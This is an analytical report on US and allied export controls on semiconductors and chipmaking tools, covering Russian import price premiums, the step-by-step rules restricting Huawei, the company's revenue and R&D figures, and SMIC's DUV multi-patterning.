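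After the invasion, the prices Russia paid for sanctioned goods rose, often steeply, even when the seller's government had imposed no sanctions. Korhonen and Simola (2025) found this in *From sanctions to price surges* by comparing sanctioned with unsanctioned goods in other countries' records of exports to Russia. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), they found that Chinese goods under export controls became 87% more expensive for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and 9% more expensive for buyers elsewhere.

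Such price rises can hide a fall in quantity from anyone who looks only at spending. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports the study's finding that Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so the price per unit roughly doubled. Bloomberg (2024) found a similar pattern in Russian customs data on chips, where the weight of deliveries had probably fallen steadily since 2021 while the value of high-priority imports was above its pre-war level. Russia may have been paying higher prices, or buying different chips.

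The findings in *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) are less encouraging for the sanctioning countries. Other countries fully made up for the lost exports in two-thirds of strategic products. This is compatible with a large fall in the total, because the figure counts types of product and the remaining third may include the most important ones. Overall, Russian import prices rose by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. Part of the increase came from a 3% rise in transport and insurance costs, according to CEPII (2025), the French research centre that published the work. Exporters also raised their own prices by an average of 9%, apparently because Russian buyers had fewer alternatives.

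How much extra Russia pays depends on the comparison. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a later edition of the same series, calculated that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more for the listed goods than China's other customers were. Across all its suppliers, however, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war. Both figures can be correct. If Chinese firms sell a part to other customers for $1, the world price is $3 and Russia pays $4, then Russia pays 300% more than those customers but 33% more than the world price.

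The world price is the better benchmark for judging denial, because without the controls Russia could have bought from anyone. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the controls caused the premium, which already existed for Chinese goods in 2021. They also warn that the results depend heavily on how they treat unusual prices and combine different products. The overall premium seems to have shrunk in recent months.

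Russian industry has filled some of the gaps. According to bne IntelliNews, Simola found that the value of production of some goods had risen by between 100% and 700% in two years, too much for inflation to explain. She could not find a clear pattern, though, as Russian firms had replaced some fairly complex transmitting equipment but not simple cables. They have not replaced foreign chips. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, found that Russian weapons makers still depended on foreign electronics, most of them from Western brands. Two or three years is too short to test the learning curve in an industry this difficult.

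The trade figures measure quantity and cost at the border, but they don't track where the goods end up, and Ukrainian authorities still regularly find restricted Western components in Russian weapons. A missile maker can also afford to outbid other buyers. If a missile costs $1 million and contains $2,000 worth of chips, doubling the price of the chips makes it only 0.2% more expensive, so the controls reduce output only if the factory can't get enough chips at any price it would pay. An AI data centre is far more vulnerable to the controls because it needs thousands of advanced chips, which make up much of its cost. Enough smuggled chips to keep a missile line running might therefore make little difference to an AI developer.

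## The rules that restrict Huawei, step by step

The United States has restricted Huawei through a series of rules, most of which close a gap left by an earlier one. In 2019 Washington restricted what American firms could sell to Huawei. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to the foreign factories that made Huawei's chips, and in 2022 it began restricting the tools Chinese factories would need to replace those foreign suppliers. While the gaps were open, Huawei had months or even years to buy what the next rule would block.

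### The Entity List entry of May 2019

From 16 May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send Huawei or its 68 listed affiliates anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations. It set a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse applications. In August the Bureau added 46 more affiliates to the list.

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who is on the list. It adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. Any one department can therefore keep Huawei on the list, which gives the company another reason to expect no relief in return for a concession.

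The phrase "subject to the EAR" covers goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, and foreign goods with enough controlled American content. For most goods going to China, the threshold is 25% of their value. A chip made by TSMC in Taiwan contained far less than that, because the American machines used to make it didn't count as content. Huawei therefore lost American parts and software, including Google's apps on its new phones, but TSMC could still make its best chips. Some American suppliers also benefited from the threshold. The memory maker Micron stopped shipments in May and resumed some in June, after concluding that those products fell outside the rules.

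The Bureau's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed companies to do four things for 90 days: maintain existing networks, support phones already on the market, tell Huawei about security flaws, and work with it on 5G standards. The licence helped Huawei's customers more than it helped Huawei, because it didn't cover parts for new products. The Bureau kept renewing it, and International Trade Insights' *BIS Extends Huawei TGL While Also Restricting Supply of Foreign-Produced Items* (2020) gives 13 August 2020 as the last expiry date.

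### The foreign direct product rule

A foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools, regardless of the 25% limit on American content. The Bureau had used such rules before, and on 15 May 2020 it wrote one for Huawei.

A foreign manufacturer now needed a licence to make a chip for Huawei if it used certain American software or technology, or essential equipment based on them. Every advanced foundry used such equipment, from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. But the rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, because it was limited to items that Huawei itself had "produced or developed" (EMSNow, *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule To Target Huawei*, 2020).

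Chips already in production could ship until 14 September, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products* (2020). This gave Huawei four months to stock up. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May and told investors in July that it would stop deliveries when the period ended.

Huawei could also get chips by giving up its own designs and buying similar phone processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer that also used TSMC. The Bureau closed this gap on 17 August with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). A supplier now needed a licence for any chip made with American technology, whoever designed it, if Huawei was the buyer, recipient or user, or if the chip would go into a Huawei product. The same rule listed 38 more affiliates and replaced the temporary licence with a much narrower permission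 for security work.

The May rule cut Huawei off from its foundry. The August rule, issued fifteen months after Huawei was added to the Entity List, cut it off from almost every other foreign source of advanced chips.

### The licences for Intel and Qualcomm

Huawei was left with what the US government chose to license. Under the August rule, licence applications for 5G products still faced a presumption of denial, but the government would consider items for older networks and devices case by case. Qualcomm got a licence for 4G phone chips in November 2020, and Intel was allowed to sell laptop processors. Huawei's top phones of 2021 therefore had fast American processors but no 5G.

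Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers under this exception, according to documents that Congress released in October 2021. A licence sets the most that a company may sell, often over several years, so actual sales were probably much smaller.

In April 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, and Republican lawmakers protested. The following month the Commerce Department revoked licences held by Intel and Qualcomm. By then SMIC was making phone processors for Huawei, so losing Intel's laptop chips probably hurt Huawei more than losing Qualcomm's phone chips.

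### AI chips and chipmaking tools, 2022 and 2023

Losing TSMC made Huawei dependent on SMIC. The Bureau had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but it applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. Most tools work for several process nodes, so suppliers could still get licences for machines that would also help make 7 nm chips.

The rules of 7 October 2022 depended instead on what a factory made. They required a licence for any American item, even an ordinary one, going to a Chinese plant that made processors at roughly 16 nm or below. They also barred American citizens and residents from helping such plants without a licence, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers. Plants making older chips could still buy most tools, so a seller had to know what each building produced.

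The same rules restricted AI chips by performance. The Bureau multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with to get what is now called total processing performance, or TPP. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. In 2022 the rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

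In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 under control. It also restricted chips scoring as little as 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was high enough. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the Bureau listed two other Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries now needed a licence to supply them, as they already did for Huawei.

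The limits on AI chips had little direct effect on Huawei, because foreign foundries already needed a licence to make its Ascend chips. Their main effect on the company was to remove its strongest competitor from part of the Chinese market. The controls on chipmaking tools were the main threat to Huawei, because SMIC needed those tools.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on lithography

American rules alone could not stop SMIC from buying advanced lithography machines, because these come from ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan. The Dutch government had blocked ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. But ASML could still sell China its best DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. These machines contained too little controlled American content to need an American licence.

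The United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to limit exports of chipmaking equipment. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July. The Dutch licence rule took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's newer immersion lithography machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards. ASML could still deliver some of them until the end of the year under licences it already had.

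China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, partly because ASML was filling old orders and Chinese plants for simpler chips were expanding. Chinese buyers were probably also stockpiling before the deadline.

The Dutch rule did not at first cover two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can also make 7 nm chips if the factory prints the finest layers in several passes. In October 2023 the Bureau lowered the limit on American content to zero for these machines when they were bound for advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government took over their licensing in September 2024. Plants for older chips may still get licences, simpler DUV machines need none, and the machines already in China keep working.

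Those machines need spare parts and regular adjustment. The American ban on helping advanced plants doesn't apply to ASML's Dutch or Chinese engineers, so whether servicing continues depends largely on the Dutch government. Ending the servicing could gradually reduce the output of machines already delivered, which export bans can't take back.

### Memory and more toolmakers, December 2024

Until December 2024, Chinese firms could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. The Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* then restricted memory stacks that move more than two gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of area, which included every type in production at the time. The rule applied to Samsung and SK Hynix because they use American technology, and it cut off Huawei's legal foreign supply of new HBM.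 Reuters had reported in August that Huawei was already stockpiling HBM.

The Bureau also added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers and several factories that work with Huawei. New direct product rules extended the controls to tools made in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The Netherlands and Japan were exempt because they have their own controls. The exemption made cooperation easier, but it left the United States dependent on how strictly its allies apply their rules.

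### One chip through the tests

Suppose a Chinese company designs a chip in Shenzhen and orders it from TSMC, which makes it in Taiwan on American tools. The chip is foreign-made and has almost no American content, so before May 2020 TSMC could ship it without a licence. Under the direct product rules, TSMC now needs a licence only if American technology helped make the chip, as it did here, and the customer or the chip itself also meets a condition.

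TSMC needs a licence to supply Huawei with even a weak chip. For an unlisted customer, the requirement depends on the chip's performance. A chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 8,000, well above the 4,800 threshold, so TSMC needs a licence for it too. It still needs one if it sends the chip to the customer's subsidiary in Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered.

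A chip performing 80 trillion such operations scores 1,280 and falls below the limits. But a customer could lie about a chip's performance or who will use it. Dies that TSMC made for another Chinese designer ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips. Since January 2025 a foundry has therefore had to presume that any processor at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption with evidence such as a trusted packaging company's confirmation that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

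| New order at TSMC | April 2020 | June 2020 | October 2020 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own design, for Huawei | No licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| MediaTek's design, for Huawei | No licence | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Powerful AI chip for an unlisted Chinese firm | No licence | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Weak 7 nm chip for an unlisted Chinese firm | No licence | No licence | No licence | Licence, unless TSMC can overcome the presumption |

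### Using Ascend chips, and Huawei's unlisted subsidiaries

In May 2025 the Bureau applied the same reasoning to chips made in China. SMIC also uses American tools, so it needs a licence to make chips for Huawei. The Bureau said in its guidance that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in breach of the rules, and that anyone who used them risked breaking American law. The department first announced that this applied "anywhere in the world", but soon removed those words.

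The guidance mainly makes Ascend chips harder to export. It didn't stop production or take away any of Huawei's suppliers, and a Chinese company with no American business had little to fear from it. But a data centre operator in Malaysia or the Gulf that also wants Nvidia chips has much more to lose.

Another gap was that an Entity List entry doesn't automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule, Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020) points out that some of Huawei's were not on the list. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Suppliers would have had to check their customers' owners, not just their customers' names, against the list.

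The rule lasted about six weeks. China had responded to American measures by tightening its controls on rare earths, which many industries need. After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce, both sides suspended some of their restrictions, including this one. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the pause from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. In December 2026, Huawei's unlisted subsidiaries are therefore still outside the Entity List restrictions, unless they are buying on behalf of a listed company. The truce shows that China can also use a chokepoint, and that the United States will bargain over some of its controls.

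### Remote use of chips since November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent American chips that it was not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

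The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, regulates the chips in the data centre rather than the rental service. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. An operator that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. Operators already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

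The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. Under that wording, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

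Under the rule, the Bureau will consider applications for other kinds of access case by case, with no presumption of denial. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, need no licence. The limits of this exemption could be hard to enforce, because the same chips can train a language model and the operator may not know what its customer is running.

To make smuggling harder, the rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies with American parents that meet reporting requirements. Some sales to China itself remain legal. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already eased the review of some Nvidia chips in January 2026.

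Huawei loses little directly under the remote-access rule, because it makes its own AI chips. It could even gain customers if Chinese developers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad switch to its Ascend chips, provided it can make enough of them.

### The measures before Congress

Congress may soon tighten the controls by law, which would make them harder for a president to trade away. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill. The measures gained support after a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, The Business Times, 2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson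 and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of AI chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Both bills concern American chips, so neither would make it harder for Huawei to produce its own. The MATCH Act could affect Huawei more, because it is meant to align allied controls on chipmaking tools with American ones.

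## What happened to Huawei's sales, profits and research

Huawei's revenue kept growing in 2019 and 2020, after the US added the company to the Entity List, and then fell by 29% in 2021. It grew again from 2022, slowly at first and quickly in 2024, but in 2025 it was still slightly below its 2020 record. The figures below are in billions of yuan and come from the company's annual reports and its half-year results for 2026.

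| Year | Revenue | Change | Net profit | R&D | R&D as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | +19.5% | 59.3 | 101.5 | 14.1% |
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19.1% | 62.7 | 131.7 | 15.3% |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% | 64.6 | 141.9 | 15.9% |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% | 113.7 | 142.7 | 22.4% |
| 2022 | 642.3 | +0.9% | 35.6 | 161.5 | 25.1% |
| 2023 | 704.2 | +9.6% | 87.0 | 164.7 | 23.4% |
| 2024 | 862.1 | +22.4% | 62.6 | 179.7 | 20.8% |
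| 2025 | 880.9 | +2.2% | 68.0 | 192.3 | 21.8% |
| First half of 2026 | 467.8 | +9.6% | 23.8 | 121.4 | 25.9% |

The May 2019 Entity List entry is hard to see in Huawei's yearly totals, partly because the company had stocked up. *Backfire*, an October 2025 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, finds that Huawei's stocks of raw materials grew by more than 86% from 2017 to 2018, the year of the ban on ZTE. Sales collapsed only after the 2020 rules stopped TSMC's deliveries. Losing TSMC therefore probably did much more damage than losing American parts, although the stockpile delayed the effect of both.

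Net profit is a poor guide to how Huawei was doing. Its sales fell most in 2021, yet it made its largest profit that year, mainly because it booked the proceeds of selling Honor, its budget phone brand. Profit fell by more than two-thirds in 2022, when there was no gain of that size. Selling businesses also raised profit in 2023.

BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026) reports that Huawei's sales rose in the first half of 2026, with all its businesses growing, but net profit fell by 36%. R&D spending rose by about 24 billion yuan while profit fell by about 13 billion, and much of the decline was therefore Huawei's own choice. The worldwide boom in AI data centres had also made memory chips more expensive. Huawei's operations used 39.9 billion yuan in cash, after generating 31.2 billion a year earlier, and its inventories grew by 42% in six months.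 That looks like stockpiling, though more expensive components also raise the value of inventories.

Huawei's revenue was about 922 billion yuan in the twelve months to June 2026, which is more than in 2020. Revenue took more than five years to return to its 2020 level.

### The phones Huawei stopped selling

Revenue from phones and other consumer devices fell from 482.9 billion yuan in 2020 to 243.4 billion in 2021. This drop accounted for 94% of the fall in the company's total revenue that year.

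The phone business suffered from two separate losses, advanced chips and Google's apps. The Chinese government blocks Google's services, so buyers in China didn't miss them, but buyers in countries such as Germany and Mexico lost the Play Store, Google Maps and YouTube. Huawei found a Chinese source of phone processors in 2023, and its sales at home recovered strongly. But its share of the world market, which fell from 20% in 2019 to almost nothing, had recovered to only 4% by December 2024, according to ITIF. The missing apps are probably a large part of the reason, though a company short of chips would also serve its home market first.

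Huawei sold Honor in November 2020 to a group of private and state-backed investors for 100 billion yuan, or $15.2 billion. The sale freed Honor from the Entity List restrictions, so it could buy foreign chips again. ITIF argues that a fair comparison should include Honor's sales. Huawei had 37–38% of the Chinese phone market in 2019 and 2020, when it still owned Honor, and the two companies together averaged 29% from 2022 to 2024. Including Honor is a reasonable way to judge the damage to China's phone industry, but Huawei no longer earns anything from the phones Honor sells.

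Huawei also came to depend more on China, which provided 59% of its revenue in 2019 and 70% in 2025. Over that period, sales in China rose from about 507 billion yuan to 616 billion, while sales abroad fell from about 352 billion to 265 billion. Export controls are only one cause of the fall abroad, because a number of governments have also kept Huawei out of their 5G networks. The pattern reversed in 2025, when nearly all of the small increase in revenue came from abroad. Zhang (2026), in *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’*, reports that revenue from China hardly changed that year, while revenue from the rest of Asia and the Pacific grew by 16%.

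### What filled the gap

Most of the 2024 recovery came from phones and other devices for Chinese consumers. Huawei's share of the Chinese smartphone market had fallen to about 5% in 2021. By 2024 it was 16.6%, just ahead of Apple's (Lim, *Huawei revenue exceeded $118 billion last year*, 2025). In the second quarter of 2026 Huawei led the market with 23% (Yicai, *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls by Over a Third*, 2026). It grew again in the third quarter, although the market shrank by 15.4% (TechNode, *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter*, 2026).

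The table shows growth rates for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 rates come from TelecomLead's *Huawei reports 22% revenue surge, with 71% of sales from China*.

| Division | Revenue in 2025 (billion yuan) | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and computing infrastructure | 375.0 | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Phones and other consumer devices | 344.5 | 38.3% | 1.6% |
| Digital power | 77.3 | 24.4% | 13% |
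| Technology for cars | 45.0 | 474% | 72% |
| Cloud | 32.2 | 8.5% | −3.5% |

Consumer revenue in 2025 was still 138 billion yuan below its 2020 level, while everything else together brought in about 128 billion more. (Huawei has redrawn its divisions since 2020, so the split is approximate.)

Huawei's car business gets the most attention but provides only about 5% of its revenue. Huawei supplies carmakers with driver assistance, software and components rather than building cars itself, and it sells some models through an alliance of five brands. It reported the unit's first profit in 2024. TechNode puts the alliance's deliveries in 2025 at 589,100 vehicles, 32% more than the year before. Growth slowed to 18.6% in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). The digital power business is much larger than the car unit but seldom mentioned. It makes equipment for uses such as solar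 plants and energy storage.

Huawei's cloud revenue from outside customers fell in 2025, while Alibaba, the market leader in China, reported cloud growth of 36%, according to TrendForce's *Huawei 2025 R&D Spending Reaches Record 192.3B Yuan, 22% of Revenue* (2026). Huawei includes AI chip revenue in its infrastructure division, and the division's total doesn't show how much the chips bring in. The division grew by only 2.6% in 2025, so if AI chip sales boomed, weak sales of network equipment must have offset most of the increase.

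HarmonyOS, Huawei's replacement for Google's Android, matters more for the company's independence than for its revenue. Huawei launched it in August 2019, and by the end of 2024 it ran on more than a billion devices, a number ITIF treats as a threat to Android and Windows. But the billion includes tablets, watches and household appliances, and the earlier phone versions could still run Android apps. Huawei released the first version fully independent of Android in October 2024. That version and its successor were on 36 million devices at the end of 2025, with about 350,000 apps and services in Huawei's store. Huawei wrote in its 2025 annual report that HarmonyOS had crossed the line between life and death. That may be true in China, but 36 million devices is a small base for challenging Android worldwide.

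### What Huawei might have earned without the restrictions

Huawei's recovery doesn't show how large the company would be today without US restrictions, but extending its earlier growth gives one estimate. Revenue rose by 15% in the first half of 2018, the same rate as a year earlier and the slowest since 2013, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *China’s Huawei says first-half revenue rises 15 percent to $47.7 billion*. Growth for the whole of 2018 was higher, so 15% is a cautious starting point. The table starts from 2018 revenue of 721 billion yuan and makes three assumptions about what would have happened next.

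| Assumed growth | Revenue in 2021 | Revenue in 2025 | Actual 2025 revenue lower by | Total shortfall, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% every year | 1,097 | 1,918 | 54% | 3,669 |
| 15% in 2019, then two points less each year | 1,040 | 1,312 | 33% | 2,247 |
| 15% in 2019, then half the previous rate each year | 925 | 958 | 8% | 1,006 |

Constant growth of 15% is hard to believe. Huawei was already one of the world's largest phone makers in 2018, when global phone sales had stopped growing, and operators spend less on equipment once they have built their 5G networks. The other two assumptions are more plausible, but they give different estimates of how far Huawei has recovered. The gap would have shrunk from 31% in 2021 to 8% in 2025 if growth had halved every year, but only from 39% to 33% if growth had fallen by two percentage points a year.

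Huawei lost a great deal of revenue in either case. Even if its sales had stayed at the 2020 level for five years, it would have taken in 731 billion yuan more than it did, or about ten months' revenue. This figure counts Honor's sales as lost and includes the effects of bans on Huawei's network equipment, the pandemic and weak consumer spending in China, so export controls did not cause all of the loss. On the other hand, Huawei might have put less effort into cars if its phones had kept selling, so some of the revenue that replaced phone sales may be a result of the restrictions.

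### How much the state contributed

Chinese governments supported Huawei long before 2019. ITIF puts the total up to that year at $75 billion, made up of $46.3 billion in credit facilities, $25 billion in tax breaks, $2 billion in subsidised land purchases and $1.6 billion in grants. Because a company has to repay a loan, cheap credit is worth only the interest saved, while a grant is worth its full amount. If Huawei had drawn the whole $46.3 billion at two percentage points below the market rate, it would have saved about $0.9 billion a year.

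Since the restrictions, the largest share of Huawei's state support has gone to chip factories. ITIF reports that Huawei has received more than 215 billion yuan from the central government and the city of Shenzhen to acquire two chip plants and build at least three more. That is more than the company's R&D budget for 2025. As with Russia's strategic firms, state support may partly explain Huawei's healthy finances.

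A tax rule from 2023 lets chip companies deduct up to 220% of their research spending from taxable profit. At China's normal corporate tax rate of 25%, a company that spends 100 yuan on chip research can save up to 55 yuan in tax instead of the usual 25, so the state can end up paying for more than half of the research.

State-owned customers also help Huawei. China Mobile gave it 60% of its contracts for 5G network stations in 2021, and 52% of a $1.1 billion order for 2023 and 2024, while Ericsson and Nokia got 13%. How much of this business was support is hard to say, because Huawei would have won many of the contracts on merit. ITIF also counts the Honor sale as state help, but that is hard to judge too. The investors got a working phone company for their 100 billion yuan, so the sale was a subsidy only if they overpaid. Either way, it brought Huawei a large amount of cash when it most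 needed it.

Some of this support would have come without American pressure, because Beijing had favoured Huawei for years and wanted a domestic chip industry before 2019. The factories look more like a response to the restrictions, since Huawei had little reason to own chip plants while TSMC was making its chips.

### Whether the controls made Huawei more innovative

In October 2026 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, asked two reporters from The New York Times to "pass on our thanks" to Donald Trump. He also asked them to mention the "Trump Corridor", a gilded hallway at the company's headquarters. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) recounts the interview, which the newspaper published on 26 November. Two days earlier a federal jury in New York had found Huawei guilty of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud linked to Iran, verdicts the company rejects. Ren has a strong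 interest in presenting American pressure as a favour, but a few years earlier he had described survival as Huawei's main goal.

ITIF also argues that Huawei is more innovative than it was before the controls, and that the change hurt American companies. It cites as evidence Huawei's record R&D spending, HarmonyOS, and the company's claim to have replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. It adds that Huawei's share of the world market for telecom equipment rose from 29% in early 2018 to 31% in 2024.

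The R&D figures are weaker evidence than they look. ITIF's own data show that Huawei's research spending more than tripled between 2013 and 2020 after inflation, or at least 17% a year. From 2020 to 2025 it grew by about 6% a year before inflation. R&D jumped from 16% of revenue to 22% in 2021 because sales collapsed, while spending rose by less than 1%. That share is also ordinary for the industry. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025* puts Ericsson at 21% of sales and Nokia at 23%.

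Huawei protected its research when money was short, which many companies would not have done. ITIF counts more than 17,000 additional research staff between 2019 and 2024. But a larger Huawei would also have spent more on research. If it had kept spending 15.9% of revenue on R&D, as in 2020, its 2025 budget would have been about 152 billion yuan assuming revenue growth halved every year, or about 209 billion assuming growth slowed by two percentage points a year. The actual figure, 192 billion, is between the two, so it is unclear whether the controls raised or lowered Huawei's research spending.

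The restrictions changed what Huawei's research spending was for. An engineer who redesigns a circuit board to avoid an American part may end up with a board that does the same job as before. The Chinese-made chip that brought Huawei's phones back in 2023 was a 7 nm chip. Making it without TSMC was a real achievement for Chinese industry, but Huawei's customers could already buy a phone with a 7 nm chip, made by TSMC, in 2018.

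Much of the work also began before the controls. ITIF describes how Huawei prepared for a cut-off after a critical report by a US House of Representatives committee in 2012. It was probably working on its own operating system by 2013 or 2014, joined SMIC in a chip research venture in 2015, and set up a fund for chip start-ups early in 2019, before the US added it to the Entity List. Huawei would therefore have had some substitutes even without the controls. Fear of restrictions may have been enough to start the work, but in that case the controls of 2019 and 2020 account for less of it.

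HarmonyOS is ITIF's best example. Two months before the listing, a Huawei spokesperson said that the company would use its backup systems only in extenuating circumstances. As long as Huawei could use Android, it had little reason to ask customers and app developers to switch. The controls probably led Huawei to turn its backup system into a product. They may also have helped Huawei's Chinese suppliers, who gained a large customer that had previously bought from American firms, much as the learning-curve argument predicts.

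ITIF estimates what American suppliers would have sold without the controls, but does not make a similar estimate for Huawei's innovation. It estimates that the suppliers lost at least $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024. Because sales under licence are not public, the calculation assumes that American companies received about 33% of Huawei's operating costs before the restrictions and 15% afterwards. One version assumes that Huawei's sales would have grown at the average rate of Alphabet, Apple, Ericsson, Nokia and Microsoft. Others allow for Huawei dropping American suppliers by 2027 even without the controls.

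The 33% is hard to reconcile with another number in *Backfire*, which puts American exports to Huawei at just over $11 billion when the company was listed. Huawei's operating costs in 2018 were a little under $100 billion, so the American share was closer to 12%. Goods that American firms make abroad could explain part of the difference. But if the share fell from 12% to the 5–10% that ITIF's anecdotal evidence suggests, the loss over the four years would be roughly $7 billion to $26 billion. The estimate also leaves out sales that American firms gained when Huawei's phones disappeared from the shops and some customers bought iPhones or phones with Qualcomm chips.

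The damage is easier to see for individual suppliers. Qorvo, which makes radio chips, earned 13% of its revenue from Huawei in 2019 and 5% in 2021, and then stopped reporting significant sales to the company. Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing machines, lost Huawei's business to its Japanese competitor Advantest, which the American controls did not restrict in the same way. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43% in 2020 to 58% in 2024, and Teradyne's fell by about as much. Huawei's move to Advantest can explain only part of that shift, because Advantest also profited from demand for testing AI chips.

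## How Huawei gets advanced chips made without the best tools

Since Huawei lost TSMC, its design arm HiSilicon has had to rely on SMIC, which has only DUV machines to print advanced chips with.

Design seems to be a smaller problem for Huawei than manufacturing. The company has lost access to software from Synopsys and Cadence, the American firms whose tools dominate chip design, but it has still released a series of phone processors. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took a recent one apart for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found that its cores were a few generations behind the best, but better than expected given the manufacturing process.

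### Printing finer lines than the machine can draw

Light spreads as it passes through a stencil, so a lithography machine can't print lines as close together as it likes. The smallest possible pitch, meaning the distance from one line to the next, is

pitch = 0.5 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nm and have an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nm, or roughly 80 nm in real production. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With an NA of 0.33 the limit is about 20 nm, although factories stay well above it.

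"7 nm" is the name of a class of chips, and nothing on them has to measure 7 nm. SMIC has had three generations in this class, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 32.5 nm in the lowest layer of wiring in N+3, less than half the smallest pitch a DUV machine can print in one exposure.

One way around the limit is to print every second line, etch the pattern into the wafer, and then print the missing lines with a second stencil. The second pattern must line up precisely with the first. ASML's best DUV machines align patterns to within 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), but even an error that small matters because the gaps between SMIC's finest wires are only about 10 nm wide.

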